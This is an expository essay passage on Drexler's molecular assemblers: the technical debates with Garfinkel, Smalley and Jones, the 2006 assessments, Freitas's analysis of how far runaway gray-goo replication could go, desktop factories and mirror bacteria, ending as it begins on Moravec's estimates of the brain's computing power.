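At 300 kelvin, *kT* is 4.1 × 10^−21 joules. An arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre therefore shakes with σ = 0.020 nanometres, about an eighth of the length of a carbon–carbon bond (0.154 nanometres).

Drexler took the spacing of atoms on a diamond surface, *d* = 0.25 nanometres, as the distance from the right site to the nearest wrong one. The chance of finding the tip at the wrong site, relative to the chance of finding it on target, is e^(−*k*ₛ*d*²/2*kT*), where *k*ₛ is the arm's stiffness, so a softer arm is far more likely to miss.

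| Stiffness (N/m) | Spread of the tip (nm) | Wrong site relative to right site |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.020 | 2 in 10^33 |
| 5 | 0.029 | 4 in 10^17 |
| 1 | 0.064 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | about 1 in 2 |

Drexler concluded that a stiffness above 5 newtons per metre keeps this kind of error below one in 10^15. An arm a tenth as stiff would miss about once in forty attempts. Cooling helps less than stiffening, because even cooling the arm to the temperature of liquid nitrogen only halves the spread in its position.

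Diamond can meet the condition if the arm is thick enough. A solid diamond rod 100 nanometres long and 30 thick has a bending stiffness at the tip of roughly 120 newtons per metre. A rod of the same length but 10 nanometres thick has a stiffness of only about 1.5, because bending stiffness is proportional to the fourth power of the thickness. A protein rod 30 nanometres thick would be hundreds of times softer than the diamond one, and its tip would wander by about a tenth of a nanometre. This is why the plan needs its third stage. Ribosomes work with soft parts, but they hold their molecules in a close-fitting pocket rather than reaching a site with a free arm.

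Moving the arms faster also produces more heat. An arm ten million times shorter than a metre-long one could complete ten million strokes in the time the longer arm takes for one. In a 1995 paper, Drexler calculated that 100 kilograms of such arms at full speed would lose about 100 megawatts to friction. At a thousandth of that speed, the loss would drop to 100 watts, and the arms would still process a hundred times their own mass every second. He warned that these figures leave out conveyors, power supply and cooling, but even with a very large allowance for this equipment, the machine would still be productive.

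Treating atoms as perfectly still is therefore harmless for a stiff arm. But the formula covers only reactions in the wrong place, on the assumption that the right reaction happens in the right place. Most of the later dispute was about that assumption.

### The exchange of 1990

Technical criticism was slow to appear in public. The science journalist Simson Garfinkel (1990) put the doubts of several MIT chemists to Drexler in *Critique of Nanotechnology*, published in the *Whole Earth Review*, which printed two rounds of argument.

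Robert Silby, a professor of chemistry, objected that Drexler treated molecules as mechanical parts even though they vibrate and bend. Drexler answered that every machine vibrates and bends, and that only the amount matters. His reply is correct for diamond, as the figures above show, but Silby's objection still applies to a loosely built protein arm.

Garfinkel also doubted that an assembler's arm could grip any piece of any molecule. A lone atom sticks to almost anything, and pulling it off again might take more energy than the machine has. Molecular fragments are easier to handle, but each protein that moves them binds only one or two kinds. Drexler agreed that no single gripper could handle every fragment but said none needed to, because the arm would use many specialised tools with the same handle. Garfinkel thought this only restated the problem, since nature uses a separate protein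 for nearly every fragment. Drexler pointed out that chemists make a huge variety of products with a limited set of reactions. Garfinkel's argument rules out a universal hand but does not settle how many tools an assembler would need, and neither man had an estimate.

The machine also has to find its molecules. To see them, it would need light with a wavelength as short as an atom, which means X-rays, and a machine this small could not generate X-rays without breaking apart. Drexler had never proposed this. He said that factory robots also take their parts from a conveyor in a known position instead of searching for them. Garfinkel asked who loads the conveyor, and complained that diffusion, the random drift of molecules, seemed to switch on and off as needed in Drexler's designs. Drexler answered that molecules drift quickly through a liquid but hardly at all through a solid wall, so the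 machine can use diffusion outside and exclude it inside. The physics is sound, but the difficulty moves to the entrance, which must admit the right molecules and keep out everything else.

Rick Danheiser, another MIT chemist, thought that some structures in a drawing of Drexler's mechanical computer could not exist. They included a ring resembling cyclobutadiene, a molecule with four carbon atoms joined by alternating single and double bonds, which starts to react at 25 kelvin. Drexler replied that cyclobutadiene reacts with other molecules of its own kind, which a ring locked inside a machine would never touch. He telephoned Danheiser and reported that Danheiser agreed. Garfinkel still objected, pointing to the strained angles in such rings. Strain makes a molecule more reactive but does not by itself make it fall apart, and Drexler could replace the part in any case.

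Garfinkel's best point, which received the least attention, was that chemists think of a reaction as a movement of electrons, after which the atoms rearrange, whereas Drexler's drawings show balls, pegs and springs. Drexler conceded that this mechanical model describes how molecules vibrate and rotate, but not how they react. The model is therefore good enough for gears, bearings and the swing of the arm, but it fails in the third step of the cycle, where the arm is supposed to make a bond. The designer needs quantum-mechanical calculations or experiments for each reaction in that step.

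The two sides also disagreed about what counts as evidence. James Nowick, then finishing a doctorate in chemistry at MIT, said that in his field nobody could publish a prediction without results. Drexler compared his work with that of the British Interplanetary Society, whose members showed in the 1930s that rockets could reach the Moon. Garfinkel objected that if he proved one arrangement of atoms impossible, Drexler could draw another and ask about that one.

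### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. In 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that self-replicating assemblers were impossible for two reasons. The first was the problem of fat fingers. In a typical reaction, five to fifteen atoms near the site influence one another, so a machine with full control would need a finger for each. The fingers would also be made of atoms, and a space about a nanometre wide has no room for that many fingers. The second was the problem of sticky fingers. The atom being moved would bond to the finger and often fail to come off.

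Drexler, Freitas, Merkle and others replied that many reactions need only two partners, one fixed to a surface and the other on a single holder. They argued that the remaining atoms stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours, and that stickiness ruins only some reactions. They also pointed out that the ribosome builds proteins to exact specifications without suffering from either problem, which it could not do if the problems were fundamental.

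In a 2003 open letter, Drexler accused Smalley of attacking a straw man and wrote that he had always proposed positioning reactive molecules, never manipulating individual atoms. Smalley had misread the technical proposal, but Drexler's denial is too strong, because the wording of his popular 1986 book encouraged the misreading. The book describes machines "able to grasp and position individual atoms", and Drexler admitted to Garfinkel in 1990 that he had sometimes used language that suggested this.

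Smalley accepted that he and Drexler both ruled out the kind of assembler Smalley had described, and he changed his argument. An assembler that uses something like an enzyme can do precise chemistry, he wrote, but enzymes work in water, and life in water cannot make a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper or aluminium. He said an assembler that works without water depends on a kind of chemistry "that has eluded us for centuries", and he asked Drexler to describe it.

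Drexler called it machine-phase chemistry. Conveyors and arms bring the molecules together, instead of random motion in a solvent. Atoms built into the tool around the reactive site can have the same effects as a solvent or catalyst. The arm holds the two reactants in the best alignment while they collide more than a trillion times a second, and it keeps them away from anything else they might react with. If a reaction still gives the wrong product, the designer chooses other conditions or another target product.

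Smalley answered that the reactions that work reliably this way would make "a very, very short list", because an arm cannot fully control how the atoms are arranged. Describing the shape of a group of ten atoms takes 24 numbers, not counting the group's position and orientation. An arm controls six, three for position and three for orientation. The forces between the atoms determine the rest, and they may lead to a different product from the one the designer wants.

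But chemists control none of these numbers for any single molecule in a flask, and their reactions still succeed most of the time. The lack of full control therefore doesn't rule out an assembler, but an assembler's reactions would have to succeed far more often. Drexler noted in a 1995 paper that chemists consider a yield of 90 percent high, and that 200 steps in a row at this yield turn a tonne of starting material into less than a milligram of product. To complete a million steps without a mistake even half the time, an assembler could make only about one uncorrected error per 1.4 million steps. Drexler argued that positioning removes most of the side reactions that reduce yields in a flask. It probably removes many of them, but the number depends on the reaction.

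Neither Smalley nor Drexler settled the dispute. Smalley gave no calculation to show that the list is short, and he wrongly treated Drexler's failure to present a working strategy as an admission that none exists. Drexler referred Smalley to *Nanosystems* and to computer studies by Merkle and others. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose analysis appears with the letters, rejected the claim that enzymes work only in water and cited support for one of Drexler's tools, which pulls single hydrogen atoms off a surface. The tool works because its tip binds hydrogen more strongly than the surface does. The tip must be cleared of hydrogen before its next use, so a complete assembler also needs a reaction that removes it.

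### Soft machines in water

Smalley thought assemblers were impossible, while Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, thought Drexler had chosen the wrong kind of machine. In a passage from *Soft Machines* that appears in the Foresight Institute's *Which ways to advanced nanotechnology*, Jones wrote that he did not think the approach "fundamentally contradicts any physical laws". He thought some of its supporters underestimated the constant jostling by surrounding molecules (Brownian motion) and the strong forces that make small surfaces stick together.

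Jones and Drexler both regard the cell as proof that powerful molecular machinery can exist, as Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use* explains. Drexler reasons that engineers should easily beat biology. As Jones summarizes this reasoning in *The future of nanotechnology*, published in *Physics World*, biology relies on unpromising soft materials and the accidents of evolution, while engineers have the best materials and can plan. Jones answers that biology's methods suit the conditions it works in. Proteins work by changing shape, which a rigid part cannot do. Jostling brings molecules to them without added energy, and stickiness helps their parts assemble themselves.

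A rough calculation supports him on transport. A small molecule in water drifts 10 nanometres in about 20 billionths of a second, without a conveyor or power supply. Drifting a centimetre would take it several hours. Diffusion is therefore very fast inside something the size of a cell, though it seems far too slow to an engineer used to large machines.

Supporters of the diamond approach had answers about friction and sticking. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that the physicist Richard Feynman discussed tiny bearings in 1959 and suggested running them dry, and that Drexler analysed in 1987 how the symmetry of two surfaces can keep them from locking together. When Jones published a critical article in 2008, Freitas and Merkle replied that several of his points were known research challenges and "not showstoppers", in a letter reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Research challenges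 for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*. They argued that gears would run inside sealed housings, out of reach of biological debris, and that diamond motors do not depend on thermal noise as biological ones do. Their Nanofactory Collaboration had kept a list of unsolved technical problems since 2001. The list includes the concerns of Jones and of the physicist Philip Moriarty, and the project describes it as almost certainly incomplete.

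In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, Jones complained that opponents considered the flaws too obvious to argue about, while supporters answered every criticism by saying that *Nanosystems* had already worked it all out. His own arguments do not refute a sealed, dry assembler, but they show why one would be harder to achieve. The machine has to shut out the water and jostling that cells exploit, and somebody has to build the first one. Jones told Open Philanthropy that he doubted soft machines could ever build hard ones. If he is right, the third stage of Drexler's plan fails and the hard machines need another starting point.

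### The assessment of 2006

The US National Research Council's 2006 review of the federal nanotechnology programme, which Congress had requested, included four pages on whether this kind of manufacturing is feasible. The committee identified no specific flaws in Drexler's calculations but declined to rely on them. In passages quoted by Open Philanthropy, it wrote that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency that such systems could eventually achieve "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". The committee observed that Drexler's questions fell outside both ordinary science, which looks for new knowledge, and ordinary engineering, which designs things that people can build more or less immediately. It recommended funding experiments that would connect the abstract models to the laboratory.

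Drexler welcomed this as the informed judgement he had waited twenty years for. It was more favourable than the verdict of Britain's Royal Society, which had found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. But the Royal Society had given the subject only two pages and cited little beyond the letters between Drexler and Smalley, one paper that Drexler co-wrote and the opinion of one chemist. The American committee examined the subject more thoroughly and ended up undecided. That does not confirm the figures in *Nanosystems*, but it does count against Smalley's claim that basic chemistry had already ruled assemblers out.

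Open Philanthropy later interviewed five people, among them Drexler, Jones and Moriarty. Most found some form of the technology plausible in principle, though Moriarty expected it to work only with a limited range of materials. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, thought a well-funded and coordinated effort might need only a decade, while the others thought it would take longer.

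### Experiments with atoms and molecules

Researchers had moved single atoms well before the debate with Smalley. In 1990 a team at IBM spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, using a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument with a fine tip that can sense and push single atoms on a surface. Drexler called this the first clear demonstration of positioning individual atoms, but acknowledged that the method could not make stable structures of practical interest. The xenon atoms only rested on the surface. A group at Osaka University later moved single atoms by mechanical force, using a related instrument that needs no electric current.

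An assembler has to make strong bonds, and experimenters have done this too. *Constructing covalent organic nanoarchitectures molecule by molecule via scanning probe manipulation* describes structures whose molecules a probe joined one at a time with covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons. It also answers Smalley directly. A flat surface confines the molecules to two dimensions and lines them up, providing control that he thought only extra fingers could provide. This is strong evidence against the problem of fat fingers as a general law. Such control is harder to get when building a solid object, where the next atom may have to go into a corner or an overhang. The probe is also part of a laboratory instrument vastly larger than anything it builds.

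Other chemists followed a path closer to Jones's and made machines out of single molecules in solution. Kay and Leigh (2015) review the field in *Rise of the Molecular Machines* and draw on biology, where molecular motors drive almost every process. The 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to three pioneers of such machines. According to *Bottom-Up Self-Assembled Supramolecular Structures Built by STM at the Solid/Liquid Interface*, one of them, Ben Feringa, has imagined molecule-sized factories that repair themselves and run on light or chemical energy. Chemists have made molecular hinges, rotors, switches and cars.

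*A molecular assembler that produces polymers* applies Drexler's term to a synthetic system that makes long chain molecules. The paper describes the practical use of molecular machines as still at the proof-of-concept stage. Chains are also easier to build than nonlinear molecules, because a chain has only one end to add to. Drexler made this point in 1986 to explain why the largest molecules that chemists could build to a complex plan were all linear.

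As of late 2026, nobody is publicly known to have built an assembler of the kind Drexler described. Researchers have succeeded in designing proteins, and they have demonstrated positioning, bonding and powered motion in separate devices. None of these devices is an arm that can take in raw molecules, build a solid object from a program and make another arm.

### Which objections apply to every design

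Garfinkel was right that one bad drawing could not settle the argument. To refute assemblers in general, an objection must follow from something they all share. A designer can leave out the unstable rings, the X-ray vision and the separate finger for every atom, so objections to those features refute only particular designs. Thermal vibration affects every design, but it rules out only those whose arms are too flexible to reach a site accurately.

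Drexler's universal assembler of 1986 would build almost anything that natural law allows. This universality linked it to von Neumann's constructor, but it was an idealisation that chemistry does not support. Drexler acknowledged in a 1995 paper that some objects may be stable once finished but fall apart at every earlier stage, like an arch without its scaffolding. Liquids and gels are also hard to build piece by piece. Drexler later told Open Philanthropy that his proposal does not include a machine that can make any possible object.

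A replicator needs much less than universality, so Smalley's short list is the most serious objection to the dry designs. Nobody has shown how long the list is. A handful of reliable reactions might be enough for a factory that makes diamond fibre, but a machine that copies itself must meet the closure condition that the designers of the lunar factory faced, applied to reactions instead of parts. Its reactions must be sufficient to build its arm, its computer, its binding sites and all its tools.

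## Runaway replication and its physical limits

Nobody has built an assembler that copies itself. If someone did, the damage would depend on how fast it multiplied and what stopped it. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* names the physicist Freeman Dyson, who spoke about self-reproducing machines in a 1972 lecture, as perhaps one of the earliest scientists to worry about this danger. The best-known version is Drexler's from 1986, which comes from two passages of *Engines of Creation*, seven chapters apart, that later accounts often merge.

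### The bottle and the biosphere

In chapter 4, Drexler describes a replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals. It contains a billion atoms and assembles a million per second, so it finishes a copy in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes to replicate in good conditions. If only the original made copies, it would make 36 in ten hours. Because the copies also replicate, the total passes 68 billion in that time. Drexler calculates that the replicators would weigh a ton within the first day and outweigh the Earth before the end of the second. Four hours later they would outweigh the Sun and planets combined, but he notes that the chemicals would run out long before then.

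Drexler uses the replicator example to illustrate productivity, and in the next pages he explains how tons of replicators, once reprogrammed, could build a rocket engine in a vat. He adds that people will soon have to think about controlling rapid replicators, but the one in his example needs prepared chemicals and stops when they run out.

Gray goo appears only in chapter 11, which describes different machines. Artificial "plants" with leaves no better than a solar cell crowd out real plants, and artificial "bacteria" eat anything. Drexler argues, without arithmetic, that assemblers could make everything ribosomes make and more, so machines based on them could displace living things much as transistor computers displaced vacuum-tube ones. The goo need not be gray or gooey. Drexler says the name emphasises that a replicator could outcompete life and still be less inspiring than a single species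 of crabgrass.

Anyone who merges the two passages imagines a replicator with the copying speed of one machine and the raw materials of the other. A replicator that runs on refined chemicals cannot consume a forest, because it lacks the equipment to break down wood, soil and everything else it would meet. A machine with that equipment would probably take longer to copy itself.

### The arithmetic of doubling

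With one doubling every 1,000 seconds, a single replicator becomes

*N*(*t*) = 2^(*t*/1,000)

after *t* seconds. Ten hours are 36,000 seconds, so *N* = 2^36, or about 69 billion. To turn numbers into weights we need the mass of one machine, which Drexler does not give. If its billion atoms are all carbon, at 2 × 10^−26 kilograms each, it weighs 2 × 10^−17 kilograms.

| Total mass of replicators | Doublings | Time |
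|---|---|---|
| 100 grams (a bottle's worth of carbon) | 52 | 14 hours |
| 1 tonne | 65 | 18 hours |
| The Earth | 138 | 38 hours |
| The Sun and planets | 156 | 43 hours |

Drexler's figures are therefore right, though slightly imprecise. The replicators would take about five hours to grow from the mass of the Earth to that of the Sun, so his "another four hours" is correct only if counted from the end of the second day.

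The results depend much more on the doubling time than on the assumed mass of the machine. Every entry in the table is proportional to the doubling time, so at 10,000 seconds per copy, the replicators would need 16 days to outweigh the Earth. A machine ten times heavier would reach each milestone in the table only 55 minutes earlier.

The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant through all 138 doublings, food and energy never run out, waste heat disappears, every copy works and nobody interferes. None of these assumptions holds in reality, but they fail at very different points, and some of the failures make surprisingly little difference.

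### Food, fuel and distance

In April 2000, Robert Freitas replaced several of these assumptions with measured quantities in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. He used the word "ecophagy" for the consumption of the living environment. He estimated that all living things contain 1.1 × 10^15 kilograms of carbon, about five billion times less than the mass of the Earth. Drexler's replicators would use up this carbon after 105 doublings, or 29 hours, only nine hours sooner than they would consume the whole Earth.

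Freitas also thought the machine could be smaller and faster, estimating that a minimal replicator needs about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. If every part went to work as soon as it was finished, one such machine could turn all the available carbon into copies in 7,600 seconds, just over two hours. If each machine had to be complete before it started, the process would take about three hours. At one second per copy, converting the whole biosphere would take 76 seconds, but Freitas thought this speed was probably unachievable because such fast arms would overheat and make mistakes. By Drexler's figures, a molecular force sensor's error rate rises from 0.2 percent at room temperature to 16 percent at 1,000 kelvin.

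Carbon is one of eight elements used in the published designs for diamond machinery. Living matter and rock contain little sulphur compared with what the designs need. Freitas calculated that waiting for sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower, so that each copy would take about three and a half days instead of two hours. A shortage of iron similarly limits the growth of plankton in the open ocean. A designer might avoid some of the scarce elements.

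The Earth-sized swarm could not get enough energy. Replicators could use living matter as both fuel and material, but most rock has already reacted with oxygen and will not burn. The natural radioactivity of rock supplies less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while the designs need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre of machine. Sunlight does not reach below the surface. A runaway replicator could therefore threaten the thin layer of life on the Earth but not the planet itself.

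Distance also slows replication. Replicators in the middle of a colony soon run out of material, so only those at the edge can multiply. If the edge moves outward at a constant speed, the area covered grows with the square of the time, and each doubling takes longer than the one before. Freitas assumed that the machines drift at the average wind speed, about 10 metres per second. From a single starting point, they would need about a month to cover the globe. Ten thousand evenly spaced starting points would reduce this to six hours, but an accidental release would not be spaced that way and would take weeks.

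### Copies that fail

Copying errors slow the growth less than one might expect. If half of all copies don't work, the population grows by half in each cycle instead of doubling, and it reaches the mass of the Earth after 65 hours instead of 38. Even if only one copy in ten works, it takes less than twelve days. Errors stop the growth only when the average machine makes fewer than one working copy before it breaks down, the same condition that Moravec set for his asteroid factories.

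This condition is harder to meet in some environments than in others. Drexler pointed out that an assembler could put nearly every atom in the right place, but that a single particle of radiation could still disable one of its tiny parts. He proposed including spare parts. Freitas calculated the shielding needed by a replicator that floats in sunlight, where ultraviolet light breaks chemical bonds. A core 59 nanometres in radius would need about 215 nanometres of graphite around it to last long enough to make the 64 or so copies that Freitas required of each machine. The shield would make the replicator a hundred times heavier and increase its copying time accordingly.

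### Waste heat

Drexler wrote in chapter 4 that if fast assemblers built a slab one metre thick in a day, each square metre would give off enough heat to cook hundreds of steaks and might overheat the machinery. Freitas focused his analysis on heat. He used an estimate from Drexler's later work that building a kilogram of product releases about 100 megajoules. If replicators copied themselves every 1,000 seconds, each kilogram of them would therefore give off 100 kilowatts of heat. At that rate, a swarm with the mass of the Earth would radiate more than a thousand times as much power as the Sun.

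On Earth the heat has to escape into space. A warm surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature *T*, and it must also get rid of the sunlight it absorbs. The last doubling, which turns the remaining half of the biosphere into machines, therefore takes at least

*t* = *E* / (4π*R*²εσ*T*⁴ − *P*)

where *E* is the heat released in that doubling, *R* is the radius of the Earth, ε is 0.97 for a nearly black surface, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and *P* is the 1.75 × 10^17 watts of absorbed sunlight. In this simple model the two terms in the denominator are equal at 281 kelvin, which leaves no room for any extra heat. A warmer planet can shed more, so the replicators can work faster if they let the temperature rise.

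| Average temperature of the Earth | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | At 10 MJ/kg | At 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (4 degrees of warming) | about 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 373 K (water boils) | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Much hotter than this, the replicators destroy their own food. Sugar decomposes at 433 kelvin and wood can catch fire at about 500.

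The first row is the source of Freitas's best-known figure. Replicators that add only 4 degrees, which he put near the threshold for immediate detection by climate scientists, need about 20 months. He also described a faster case, with a copying time of 100 seconds and a temperature limit of 300 kelvin. Growth is exponential until there are 5 × 10^10 kilograms of machines, or 0.001 percent of the biosphere by mass. They then give off 5 × 10^16 watts, the most the planet can shed at that temperature. Because heat output cannot rise further, each later doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and the last 17 doublings take about seven months.

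The replicators would be hardest to notice before those seven months begin. Spread evenly over the globe, they would need less than two hours to grow from one machine to fifty million tonnes.

Freitas's heat figures are also inconsistent. Shedding heat for 20 months at 285 kelvin would remove about 5 × 10^23 joules, but he calculates elsewhere in the paper that burning the entire biosphere would release only about 10^23. Sunlight cannot make up the difference, because the ground would have absorbed most of it anyway. If living matter is the only extra fuel, the planet could shed all the heat in about four months at the same temperature. Machines this inefficient would also run out of fuel before they had converted everything, since the carbon they burn cannot be used for building. Freitas himself doubted that chemical energy alone could power a complete conversion, though living things would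 lose the carbon either way.

All these times assume the whole planet warms evenly, but an accident would start in one place and could run much hotter there. Land carries about 10 kilograms of living matter per square metre, with some 10^8 joules of usable energy. Ground just below the boiling point of water radiates about a kilowatt per square metre, so it could lose that much heat in little more than a day. An outbreak would then advance like a slow wildfire and be about as easy to see. For a single outbreak, the month it takes to spread is a more relevant limit than the 20 months.

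### Detection and defence

Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring would reveal every scenario he examined early enough for a defence. He recommended that satellites be used to monitor the Earth's surface for unexplained hot spots and that governments start a long-term research programme on countermeasures. He also called for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with free-living, non-biological artificial replicators, though software simulations could continue.

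The programmer Hal Finney replied within weeks in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000), praising the numbers but not the conclusion. He wrote that the 20-month case makes sense only if the replicators are trying to eat the whole biosphere unnoticed. He also objected to the figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram. Drexler had estimated it for systems in which saving energy is not a main goal, and Freitas himself said that plants need only 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks.

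Finney is right that the result depends on this number, and nobody has a design from which to calculate it. Freitas already argues in the paper that early machines would be wasteful, especially if they had to digest every kind of organic matter. That seems likely, but the heat limit would then depend on the replicators being inefficient, and it would protect the biosphere less and less as the technology improved.

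Finney's reply also addressed what happens after detection. Freitas imagined about 10^21 defensive machines, with a combined volume of 1,000 cubic metres, that visit every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney considered this among the most sophisticated applications of nanotechnology imaginable, yet the attackers in the same scenario cannot match the efficiency of a green plant. In a comment quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Bill Joy called such a shield so "outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone deploying it.

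Gray dust is the scenario that most challenges Freitas's optimism. In it, replicators float in the air, take their carbon from carbon dioxide and run on sunlight. Carbon dioxide is so dilute that a machine one micrometre in radius would need over three hours to collect enough carbon for a copy. The smallest machine with a full ultraviolet shield would need about 46 minutes. Growth stays exponential until the dust blocks the Sun, after which the machines shade each other and production levels off. Freitas assumed that instruments would detect a 1 percent dimming of sunlight. With a 46-minute copying time, the sky would be completely dark only three and a half hours later. His proposed defence, a fleet of machines that pull a fine net down through the atmosphere, would take about 24 hours for a single pass.

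He answered that better dust counters might detect the machines when they were a hundred million times rarer, and that once the sky is dark the defenders can catch up because the dust no longer multiplies exponentially. The calculation also leaves out the time the dust needs to spread, which for a single release would be weeks. Even so, detection and defence are separate problems in this scenario, and the paper solves the first far more convincingly than the second.

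Freitas also looked at slower routes. Replicators on the sea floor could draw on more carbon than the biosphere contains, but he estimated that they would warm the water measurably by the time they weighed 20,000 tonnes in total. Replicators made from rock and powered by sunlight would need at least 2.6 years to match the mass of the biosphere. If machines consumed living matter very slowly, new growth could replace the loss, and he put the break-even rate between 0.4 and 10 percent of the biosphere per year.

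### Factories instead of free-living machines

All these calculations assume that somebody has built a replicator able to live in the wild. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", published in the journal *Nanotechnology* in 2004, Chris Phoenix and Drexler questioned why anyone would build one. The accompanying announcement, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), summarises their argument. Drexler's original assemblers were tiny robots that each carried everything they needed. It is simpler to fix the robot arms in place inside a factory the size of a desktop printer and supply it with purified chemicals. An arm pulled out of the factory would be as inert as a light bulb pulled out of its socket.

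Drexler's atom counts from 1986 support this, since the on-board computer accounts for about two thirds of the replicator's atoms. Most of a free-floating replicator's material therefore goes into its computer, which it has to rebuild in every copy. In a factory, one computer can direct any number of arms. *Nanotech guru turns back on 'goo'* (Rincon, 2004) reports that Phoenix and Drexler expected an external computer to send the machines a stream of instructions. They called the process "autoproduction" to distinguish it from self-replication.

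Growth can still be exponential. Drexler later wrote that a 10-kilogram factory could make 10 kilograms of products in hours or less, and another factory could be one of the products. If a copy took three hours, a single factory could become a million tonnes of factories in less than four days, as long as someone kept delivering the chemicals. But the first assumption on the list has changed, because the chemicals come through a pipe that people can close, as with the replicator in the bottle.

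The argument shows that manufacturers have no reason to build free-living replicators, but it doesn't show that nobody can build them. Drexler told the BBC that the scenario "is well within the realm of physical law". In the abstract reproduced by the Foresight Institute, he and Phoenix wrote that the construction of anything like a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine "can and should be prohibited". They were more worried about ordinary non-replicating weapons, which such factories could produce in unprecedented quantities.

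The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, where Phoenix was director of research, considered an accident impossible. In a passage quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, it listed five things that gray goo would have to combine in one tiny package:

- a way to move around
- a shell that keeps out ultraviolet light and unwanted chemicals
- a full set of plans, with a computer to read them
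- a metabolism that turns random chemicals into usable material
- the equipment to build copies

Of the five, a factory arm has only part of the last, and its designers would have no reason to add the others. The centre did not rule out someone combining all five on purpose. It thought gray goo had almost no military or commercial value but some use for blackmail, and it worried about the kind of irresponsible hobbyists who release computer viruses.

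Drexler came to regret the name "grey goo". In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) explained that he had sketched a worst case in 1986 because he feared readers would be so taken with the benefits of nanotechnology that they would ignore the dangers. He expected the scenario to cause some discomfort, but he didn't expect swarms of "nanobugs" to dominate the public's idea of the field, or scientists to deny that molecular manufacturing was possible in order to calm people down. He still thought it would have been irresponsible to leave out the risks, but he would have picked a less catchy name and introduced desktop factories earlier. He wrote that the scenario would have had a lower profile if he had called it "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication".

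In 2006 Drexler blamed the fantasies about nanobots on a misreading of his book, which had explained that sensibly designed replicators would need specially prepared materials. That fairly describes chapter 4, but in chapter 11 he wrote that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers", which gave readers reason to fear an accident. His view changed because he stopped expecting engineers to use free-living assemblers.

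### Bacteria and their mirror images

Bacteria already do most of what the replicator in the bottle does. The fastest divide every 15 to 20 minutes. A bacterium weighs about 10^−15 kilograms, so at 20 minutes per division its descendants would outweigh the Earth in 44 hours. This hasn't happened in more than three billion years because bacteria run out of food, poison their surroundings with waste, and die from heat, cold, viruses and predators. Freitas notes that the fastest-dividing species can digest only certain kinds of living matter and need the right temperature and acidity. Over long periods, the average bacterium leaves about one surviving descendant.

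This is good evidence that a short doubling time is not dangerous in itself, but weaker evidence that every replicator would be kept in check. Food and energy limit anything that grows, but viruses and predators limit bacteria because they evolved alongside them. A machine made of diamond would have no such enemies at first, and perhaps neither would a bacterium built from unfamiliar molecules.

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, left-handed and right-handed. All known organisms build their proteins from one form of amino acid and their DNA from one form of sugar. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has yet made, would have all of these reversed. In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror cells themselves, recommended in the journal *Science* that nobody create such an organism unless strong new evidence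 showed that it would be safe, and that funders not support attempts to do so. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so the defences of people, animals and plants might miss much of a mirror infection. The viruses and predators that attack ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack mirror ones. The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away.

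A mirror bacterium would grow no faster than an ordinary one, and probably more slowly, because it could not use many common nutrients. How well it would feed in the wild is one of the main uncertainties. Freitas's heat limit would be irrelevant, since an organism that causes infections can do great harm without turning much of the biosphere into copies of itself. Only the absence of opposition, among the assumptions behind Drexler's calculation, might come close to being true. The concern also does not depend on assemblers, because a mirror bacterium would be modeled on existing cells.

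Scientists, funders and policy specialists discussed the warning at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror microbes. Researchers still disagree about which work a ban should cover. Single mirror-image molecules cannot reproduce, and some may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

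## Estimating the brain as a computer

Moravec's machines need a computer fast enough to do the work of a brain, and a program for it to run. Unlike assemblers, they need no new chemistry. Between 1974 and 1998, Moravec estimated the necessary speed several times, by different methods, and each time used the trend in computer prices to predict when such a computer would be available. He assumed that a computer can do whatever a brain does, and that speed was the main thing his computers lacked. Critics disputed both assumptions.

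### Counting images and counting neurons

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, began with vision, the problem he was working on:

1. The optic nerve has a million fibres, and the eye can process about ten images per second.
2. A thin layer of neurons near the retina performs one simple operation on the whole image, such as detecting edges. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as deep as such a layer.
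3. If the cortex works as hard for its size as the retina, the visual system performs 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 of these operations per second.
4. A carefully written program on a PDP-10 took 160 seconds to perform one of them on an image of a million points.

By this count the computer was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec reduced this factor to 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture. The visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain, so the whole brain would equal a million PDP-10s in computing power. In his popular 1978 essay, Moravec gave the same factor of 100,000 for vision but mentioned no reduction. He converted 10,000 operations per second into 3 million per hour, but the correct figure is 36 million.

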